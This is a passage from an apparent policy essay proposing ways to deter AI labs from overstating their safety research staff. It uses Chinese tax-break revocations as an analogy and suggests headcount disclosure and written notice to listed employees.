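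The prospect of inspection may encourage companies to correct their own errors. Beijing revoked the status of fewer than ten companies a year from 2014 to 2018, but 65 in 2020, according to Caixin Global (2021). Nationally, Yicai counted at least 6,649 revocations between the start of 2025 and July 2026. As scrutiny tightened, 69 listed companies disclosed more than 4.9 billion yuan in back taxes, late fees and fines in 2026, and Caixin Global (2026) found that most cases began with the companies' own checks. The total includes money owed over other tax breaks, and nobody knows how many companies kept quiet. These disclosures are still some reason to charge labs less when they report their own errors.

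The cheapest deterrent would be for labs to publish their research headcount each quarter by team, pay grade and employer, along with the number of people who had moved between safety and capabilities. Former employees and journalists could then spot a team that had suddenly tripled in size. But outsiders can't see what a team does, so the figures would expose sudden relabelling more easily than a slow drift into product work. Labs would also object that the figures helped rivals recruit their staff.

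The rule could require the lab to tell each person on the list, in writing, that it had counted them as safety staff. Anyone who disagreed could tell the auditor in confidence. Some would stay silent to protect the value of their shares, but a lab that had falsely listed 350 people would need all of them to stay silent.
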